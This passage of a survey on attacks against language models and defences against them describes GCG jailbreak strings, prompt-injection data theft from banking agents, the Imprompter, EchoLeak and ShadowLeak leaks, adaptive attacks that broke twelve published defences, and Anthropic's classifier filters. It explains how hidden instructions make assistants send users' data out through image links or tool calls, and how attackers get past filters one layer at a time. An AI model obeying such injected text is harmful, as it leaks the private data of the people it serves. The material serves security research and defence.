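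Claude 2 almost always resisted the attack. The researchers suspected that part of this resistance came from an input filter in Claude's public chat interface, which sometimes blocked a request before the model produced any text. They doubted that such filters would withstand targeted attacks, because attackers had defeated similar detectors for images by attacking the detector and the classifier together. The automated attack's success rates could also understate the danger from an attacker who does some work by hand. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got the model to answer nearly all of them.

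Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* on 27 July that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier that week, much shorter notice than the 90 days Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI later that year. All three companies said they were working on stronger protection, but according to the researchers nobody knew how to stop the whole class of attack. On the project page, Zou and colleagues defended publishing the full method, arguing that it was simple, similar techniques were already in print and any dedicated team would have found it. One of them, Matt Fredrikson, told Carnegie Mellon University that the direct harm from toxic chatbot replies might not be especially severe at that point. Fredrikson was more concerned about attackers hijacking systems that act without human supervision.

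### Filters for improbable text

The strings' odd appearance suggested a defence. A language model can measure how improbable a text is, usually as its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × [log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)])

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the tokens of the user's text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. Like GCG's loss, the formula uses negative log-probabilities, but for the user's input instead of the opening of the reply. GCG lowers the loss on the reply however strange the input becomes, and a perplexity filter blocks inputs that are too strange.

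Alon and Kamfonas measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small and by then old model. Nearly 90% of their GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and none that they regarded as a real attack scored below 200. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. High scores were common for very short prompts and for text with computer code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. Since GCG prompts are fairly long, they trained a classifier on both length and perplexity. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, because those read like normal prose.

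Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold just high enough to let every unmodified AdvBench request through. It caught nearly every GCG string on five open models. A stricter version, which checked the text in short segments, caught them all but flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary prompts. The researchers called rejecting one harmless prompt in ten untenable and suggested sending suspicious prompts to further checks instead.

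One such check is to have another model paraphrase the prompt before it reaches the target. A paraphrase normally keeps the request and drops the string. On Vicuna, this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without the string. On Guanaco, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for harmful requests without the string. Paraphrasing thus restores a model's own refusals, so it works well only if the model already reliably refuses harmful requests. It also reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10% to 15%.

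Other early defences relied on the strings being fragile. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models and defences against them, describes SmoothLLM, which randomly changes the input and reduced GCG's success to below 1%. A string that a search has tuned token by token tends to stop working when some of its tokens change, while a person's question is usually still clear after a few typing errors. Another method deletes tokens one at a time and passes the prompt only if a safety filter approves every shortened version. Once enough of the string is gone, little more than the harmful request is left for the filter to check. This method requires a lot of computation because it runs so many checks, and one wrong verdict can block a harmless prompt.

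### Fluent attacks and newer models

Most of these results were for strings computed without the defence in mind. Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which searched for text that was both effective and probable, but it couldn't achieve both well. As the requirement for probable text became stricter, the attack's success rate fell below that of harmful requests with no string added. The researchers concluded that filters might work better for language than they had for images, but warned that a better search method could change this.

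A better attack method appeared the next month, when *AutoDAN* (2023) reported computed attack text that read fluently, with a perplexity of 12 compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. A perplexity filter strict enough to block text this predictable would also reject more than half of all ordinary prompts. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) confirms this limitation for injections hidden in emails, where a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attack text but poorly against readable text. The paper also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. Such a filter is still useful because it blocks the easiest form of the attack, but it cannot judge the meaning of a fluent sentence.

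The success rates from 2023 do not describe current models. Companies have since replaced all five of the commercial models targeted. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tried to hijack AI agents with strings computed on a small open model. The strings succeeded in under 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

White-box attacks have also become less successful on some newer open models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three of them, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of requests against a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% against one with 1 billion and 4.0% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. The researchers kept the search short to save computing time,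 so a longer search might succeed more often against the largest model. On requests for harmful code, the success rate against GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%.

Tan and colleagues also showed how much these success rates depend on the scoring method. Many studies of GCG count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, the attack on the smallest model succeeded 93.3% of the time instead of 62.6%, because a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful.

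## Personal and company data taken through AI assistants, 2024 to 2026

An assistant connected to a bank account or mailbox can reveal current data, not only old data memorised in training, such as a phone number. It usually also has some way of sending that data elsewhere. Researchers have measured this risk in simulated banks and offices, and since 2024 they have also found flaws of this kind in assistants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI.

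### A simulated bank

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an indirect injection could make a banking assistant email a customer's details to a stranger. It uses AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built so researchers could attack AI agents without touching real accounts.

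AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email and a calendar. Each setting has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In each case, the software puts the attack text somewhere an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email, and the agent then works on the user's task.

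Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent the attacker any money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and the attack success rate.

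In the original tests, success against OpenAI's GPT-4o depended heavily on the setting. Attacks in the Slack workspace succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read there. Attacks with one travel goal never succeeded, because the agent had to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information, and it often did only one. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Researchers still use AgentDojo. In 2026, Hofer and colleagues reported that it had over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

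AgentDojo's own data-theft goals target data in material the attacker already controls or has sent, such as a security code that arrives by email. Alizadeh and colleagues targeted data the agent had seen earlier in a task, such as an account balance it had looked up before paying a bill. They combined AgentDojo's 16 banking user tasks with four injections and tested them on six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Llama 4 (17B). They made the injections by filling in a template, the simplest kind of automation, and each one posed as a message from the customer. One asked for ordinary details such as the balance and address, one for the password alone, and the other two for the password along with one or two ordinary details.

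Most models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 in 40%. Success rates varied widely between injections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked ordinary details in 93% of cases and Llama 4 in 55%, but requests for only the password failed every time on every model except Llama 4. The attacks also reduced the share of the customer's own tasks completed correctly, by 15 to 50 percentage points for most models.

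Each of these rates for a single injection comes from 16 tasks, so 93% means 15 leaks. An attack counted as a success if any one of the requested items leaked. The check the researchers outline for a wider range of data also counts items that appear in the agent's reply, even if it sends no email, so some of those leaks may have reached only the customer. The customers and their data were invented, and newer models have since replaced all six.

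### Why passwords were safer than addresses

When an injection asked for both a balance and a password, the model typically gave the balance but refused to give the password, explaining that sharing it would be a security risk. The injection still worked in the sense that the model was carrying out the attacker's request, withholding only the password.

Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason. Such training can teach a model never to put a password in an email, a rule it can apply without working out who is asking. No similar rule is possible for a balance or home address, because a banking assistant routinely has to give these to customers. To protect this data, the model would have to recognize that a request came from a file or payment note instead of the customer, and models are bad at tracking where text came from.

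The models sometimes revealed even passwords. When the injection asked for a password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in three of 16 cases and Llama 4 in two. When it asked for two other details, four of the six models revealed the password at least occasionally. The researchers don't establish why the longer list worked better, but perhaps a mostly routine request looks less like theft. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the password with other highly sensitive items, such as passport and credit card numbers.

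Alizadeh and colleagues wrote 32 more banking tasks, making 48 in all, and found that GPT-4o leaked data most often when the customer had asked it to look up account information or change security settings, and less often during payments and transfers. An injected instruction to fetch details and send them on closely resembles a request to look up those details, so it probably stands out less during a lookup than during a payment.

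### What the defences cost

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave GPT-4o four defences that come with AgentDojo. The first puts delimiters around everything a tool returns, and the model is told to ignore any instructions between them. The second is a detector, a separate classifier that scans each tool's output and stops the agent if it finds an injection. The third repeats the customer's request after every tool call. The fourth is a tool filter, which has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text and prevents it from using others later.

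| Defence | Tasks completed without attack (16 tasks) | Attack success (16 tasks) | Tasks completed without attack (48 tasks) | Attack success (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Delimiters | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Repeated request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

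The zero success rates are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from only 64 cases (sixteen tasks with four injections each). A success rate of 7.8% is five leaks, so a defence that reduced it to zero prevented five. A true rate of about 5% could still produce no leaks in 64 cases. On the larger set of tasks, no defence stopped every attack, and repeating the request stopped only about a third of them.

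The detector stopped nearly all of them, but GPT-4o then completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks, too few for a bank to offer such an assistant to customers. The tool filter did best on the larger set, where it cut leaks to 1% without reducing the number of tasks completed. It works because many tasks only require the agent to read data, whereas theft requires it to send data. Its main weakness, which Debenedetti and colleagues had already found, is that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The filter also fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. None of these injections was designed to defeat a particular defence.

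### Imprompter: injections computed for real products

Alizadeh and colleagues wrote their injections in plain English, which a customer or a filter could recognise. A year earlier, Fu, Li and colleagues (*Imprompter*, 2024) had used optimisation to produce injections that looked like gibberish but made a chatbot send personal details from a conversation to an outside server. They tested these injections on two commercial chatbots, LeChat from the French company Mistral and the Chinese service ChatGLM.

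Imprompter extends GCG, the gradient search that Zou and colleagues used to override refusals in 2023. GCG only has to make a model begin with a few agreeable words, whereas Imprompter has to make it write a complete command whose contents depend on what the user has said. The format must be exact, because a small error can stop the command from working. Fu and colleagues ran the search on open models related to those behind the two products, then tried the resulting text on the products.

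The command made the chat window load an image from the attacker's server, with the personal details in the image's address. The image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw an empty reply. The researchers tested this on 25 real conversations about job and visa applications, filling in invented details where the originals had been removed for privacy. They compared the computed text with a plain-English version of the same instruction.

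| Product and type of text | Worked as a command | Items sent that were personal details | Personal details in the conversation that were sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, computed | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, computed (better of two) | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The last two columns cover only conversations in which the command worked. Over all the conversations, the computed text took about 41% of the personal details from LeChat, compared with 21% for plain English. On ChatGLM the figures were about 58% and 19%. The conversations contained an average of 7.4 personal details each, so the attack on LeChat typically took three. When plain English worked on LeChat, it was at least as accurate as the computed text, so the advantages of optimisation were reliability and concealment. However,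 the computed text did not always transfer. Another string made for ChatGLM produced a valid command 96% of the time but sent no personal details.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for LeChat. This is closer to the result on the open model, where 79.8% of the items sent were personal details, than to the 70.4% measured on the product. Both percentages somewhat understate the attack's accuracy, because it also collected the subject of the conversation, which the researchers counted as an error.

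Fu and colleagues imagined attackers posting such text on websites where people share prompts, and some users pasting it into a chatbot without understanding it. A perplexity filter would probably have flagged these strings, whose perplexity was in the thousands, but it could miss computed text that reads fluently.

The researchers told Mistral about the flaw on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it as medium severity and fixed it four days later by no longer displaying images from outside servers. This blocked any injection that relied on such images, however it was worded. The researchers first contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the team replied a month later that it had begun working on the problem. Bitdefender also reported no evidence that criminals had used the technique.

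### EchoLeak: a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails and documents and adding them to the model's input. An outsider can therefore get text into that input by emailing an employee. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot send a company's internal data to an outside server. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case in *EchoLeak* from published information, without repeating the attack.

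The attack began when an employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with internal material. The email's hidden instructions made Copilot put sensitive details from the internal material into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's program tried to load the image, it sent the details out. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open a link or approve anything, though they did have to use Copilot in a way that brought up the email.

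Several protections failed in the same attack. Microsoft had an input filter for injections hidden in retrieved text, but the email read like a normal business message addressed to a person, and the filter let it through. An output filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser was set to load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere. Nothing kept a stranger's email apart from confidential documents once both were in the model's input.

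Layers like these are much weaker if an attacker can defeat them one at a time, but defenders often add them on the assumption that an attack must beat all of them at once. Suppose that each of three protections independently stops 99% of attempts. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded would need about a million attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which protection stopped each attempt can work on one at a time, keeping whatever succeeds, and would need about 300. Reddy and Gujral's timeline suggests that Aim Security's researchers did something similar, getting past the input filter and the link filter before they dealt with the restrictions on images.

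EchoLeak put at risk any data Copilot could retrieve for the employee, including emails and internal files. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. A victim would have had trouble noticing the attack, since the most visible sign was a broken image and the hidden instructions told Copilot not to mention the email containing them. Microsoft could look for traces more easily because the data passed through its own service.

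Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to install anything. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores describe how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, so a high score isn't evidence that anyone was harmed.

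Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included removing some kinds of links and images from outside content and adding an option to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. They favour going further and having Copilot use outsiders' emails only when an employee asks for them. That would have stopped EchoLeak whatever the email said, but it would also make Copilot less useful. For instance, an employee who asks when a project will finish might not learn that a supplier has just written to announce a delay. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their table of which defences would have worked against each part of the attack is theoretical.

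The EchoLeak paper's subtitle calls the attack the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. This claim depends on a fairly narrow definition. Imprompter had already sent test data out of LeChat without a click, although a user first had to paste in the attacker's text. Rehberger also describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. An email could make the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click.

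### How data leaves without appearing in the answer

An output filter that reads only the visible answer would have caught little in any of these cases. Stolen data can be in a link's address, which the browser uses, while the user reads only the label. The image in Imprompter was invisible. An agent can email the stolen data with one of its tools and then give the customer an ordinary reply.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail account and browse the web. A hidden instruction in an email could make Deep Research find private data in the inbox and send it in a request to the attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so it could be missing from both the user's browser and the employer's security monitoring. Researchers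 reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and the company fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that it was used against the public.

| Route | Example | What the user may notice | Where a check has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link that the user clicks | Copilot flaw of 2024 | An ordinary link | In a filter that reads the full address |
| Image that loads automatically | Imprompter, EchoLeak | An empty reply or a broken image | In the program that displays the answer |
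| Tool call | Email from the simulated bank | Possibly nothing | In the software that runs the tool |
| Request from the provider's servers | ShadowLeak | Possibly nothing | On the provider's own network |

A filter that checks only the finished answer acts too late if the chat window loads images while the answer is still appearing, because an image request may already have sent private data to an outside server. Deleting the answer, as Bing Chat's filter did, may limit the harm from an insult, but it cannot bring back that data.

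Checking the full contents of every link and tool call would close part of this gap. But software can write a name or an account number in a form that no pattern rule recognises, and many legitimate requests contain personal data, such as the passenger's name in a flight booking. The filter would need information about where the data is going and whether the user wanted it to go there, and the data itself doesn't show either.

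Lists of approved destinations help with the first question, but only if every approved site can be trusted not to pass data on. EchoLeak got around such a list. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes flaws that exposed ChatGPT users' saved memories and chat histories despite a check on links. OpenAI had fixed only some of these flaws by then. Mistral stopped displaying outside images, which was cruder than a list of approved sites but left fewer exceptions for an attacker to find.

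### Copilot and Grok in 2026

Similar flaws kept appearing after EchoLeak. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which let an attacker steal emails, security codes and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise if an employee clicked a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because it required a click. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis disclosed it.

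In August, Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw that could expose a user's private data if they clicked a link. Notebookcheck reports that the flaw had a severity score of 8.8 and that Microsoft fixed it on 18 August. Notebookcheck lists the consumer version as affected, while OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists both the personal and business versions.

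The same week, the security company Adversa AI disclosed that a prepared web page could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak data from a user's conversation when the user asked it to summarize the page. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* reports that Adversa told xAI about the flaw on 3 June and that the attack still worked on 19 August. xAI does not appear to have announced a fix since. Gridinsoft describes the attack as a controlled demonstration, with no confirmed theft of users' data.

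Researchers found all of these flaws by looking for them, and none has a known victim. That is some reassurance, but companies may never notice that an assistant has loaded one extra image. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that nobody was harmed than it would be for ransomware, which companies usually notice.

### A security vendor's test of current models

*FrontierBreach* compares how often current models follow an injection, which individual flaws reveal little about. It was produced by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services and therefore has a commercial interest in the risk. *FrontierBreach* gave agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and planted attacks based on ones PromptArmor had found in real products. The tasks came from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work. The attackers' goals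 included data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% (±5.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% (±7.1) |
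| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% (±4.0) |

Across the 21 models in the original comparison, the attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. These rates combine data theft with other goals, so they don't show how often each model would leak private data. PromptArmor designed its attacks to succeed against the strongest models, and criminals' attacks may be less effective on average. PromptArmor also tested the models as agents in its own scenarios. A company's product may have safeguards that lower the rates, or access to more data, which would make a successful attack more harmful.

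In PromptArmor's test, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the hardest to hijack, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were generally easier to hijack. This suggests that developers have made progress, but a company that updates its assistant's model can't assume the newer one is safer. Grok's rate fell from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7, while Kimi's rose from 31.4% in K3 to 50.0% in K3.1 Pro.

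Automated attacks could succeed even at the lowest rate. If each attempt on Gemini 4 Carbon had an independent 2.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But an attacker can email every employee in a company at almost no cost, and may need only one of their assistants to follow the instruction.

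## Twelve published defences tested against adaptive attacks, 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the attacks to each defence. The injections in the banking tests had not been adapted in this way. The developers of most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attack most of the rates rose above 90%. Nasr and Carlini had earlier led the work on recovering ChatGPT's training data, and the new team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

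### Four kinds of defence

Three of the twelve defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting resembles the delimiters in the banking tests, and Prompt Sandwiching resembles the repeated request. RPO adds wording that an automatic search found to make models refuse harmful requests.

Three others retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign for prompt injection.

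Four of the twelve defences are filters. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is a proprietary product.

The remaining two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably changed what the model is doing, so Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise what the tools returned. Writing a summary shouldn't involve sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from what the tools returned.

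Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. These came from four families: gradient searches such as GCG, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, searches in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. In every family, the attacker uses the result of one attempt to improve the next. The researchers assumed, as is usual in security research, that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

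### Reported and measured success rates

The clearest comparison tests seven defences in AgentDojo on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The fixed attack was a single template that comes with AgentDojo. In the adaptive attack, a language model searched for a successful injection, with up to 800 attempts at each combination. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

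| Defence | Kind | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Added text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
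| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The Protect AI rates leave out some attacker goals because the detector misclassified the data to be stolen as an attack and removed it. The 81% rate therefore doesn't mean that the detector made GPT-5 Mini easier to hijack.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, and the search raised this to 96%. Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, they succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but an attacker model still got the protected model to perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

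The defences failed for different reasons. Repeating the user's request helps only against injections that distract the model from it, and injections can work in other ways. Training on known attacks taught models to resist those attacks and little else. Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, which gained meaningful protection only from training against new attacks computed throughout the training process.

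Filters failed because many successful injections read like ordinary office messages, and a filter strict enough to block them would block real messages too. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. MELON depended on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B), the search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and 95% with it. MELON's developers had published the design, so the higher figure is the fairer one.

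The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of adapting to a defence. The fixed attack is one text, while the adaptive attack counts as a success if any of up to 800 attempts works, so part of the rise from 28% to 99% comes from repeated attempts. However, successful attacks on a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took only 14 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence. The search also received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would rarely reveal.

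### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates a defence

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with any of the seven defences or with none, but the adaptive search hijacked the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer who tested a new filter on this model using only the fixed template would report perfect protection even if the filter did nothing.

Designers of defences also see published attacks and train on them or adjust to them. In most uses of machine learning, a system fitted too closely to familiar examples still does some good on new ones that resemble them, but an attacker deliberately looks for examples that don't. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break. For instance, repeating the user's request had prevented every leak in the smaller banking test but failed in 95% of cases here.

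Surviving an adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe either, because a better attacker may still break it. The researchers argue that a good evaluation can show only that evaluators tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

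Comparing the human participants as a group with the automated search favours the humans, since hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search is therefore close to a skilled individual in performance, and an attacker can run many copies of it.

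Counting a defence as beaten once anyone succeeds also hides how often attempts failed. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That is a large improvement for a company that faces a few casual attackers, but an automated attack can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. On GPT-5 with little time to reason, however, the rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

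The researchers still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic has reported much better results for filters with a narrower purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a subject, because someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to many questions.

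The developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies of every kind on the list. Software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and automated red teaming adds new attacks. The developers train the classifiers on all this material and on harmless requests, which reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

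The input classifier judges the request. The output classifier estimates, after every token of the reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If *s*₁ to *s*ₜ are its scores so far, it effectively acts on the highest of them:

score after *t* tokens = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

With a threshold of 0.8 and scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, it stops the reply at the third token. A later fall in the score would make no difference, because the user never receives the rest.

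For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one that answered all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. The test also exposed a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

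Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each safeguard contributed. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was far more practical. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

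Those 10,000 attempts were a fixed set, although some were designed to get past classifiers. A public trial in February 2025 was more demanding. For a week, anyone could try to get a protected version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

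The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that checks the question and reply together. The original output classifier checked only the reply, and a reply in disguised language can look harmless without the question. Disguises also make the model less capable, and therefore less useful to the attacker. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

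The new system works in two stages to save computation. A probe, like those Ye and colleagues used, monitors Claude's internal activity in every conversation with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation required.

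Testers working for bounties made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system. One attack got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and none got useful answers to all eight. Testers of the older system had found 13 attacks of that severity in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding at most one. The count is therefore weak evidence that the new system is harder to break, though it clearly costs less to run. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

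Results from these weapons filters don't carry over to toxic content in general. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so even a strict filter affects few ordinary users. A would-be weapon maker also has to get detailed answers repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues used their best tester's results to assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6%. By contrast, one short answer is enough for someone who wants a racist insult or a password.

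### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no input filter with much less computing power can catch every attack. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of locking a message quickly in such a way that opening it takes a set amount of computation. A well-known version asks for the value of

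*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

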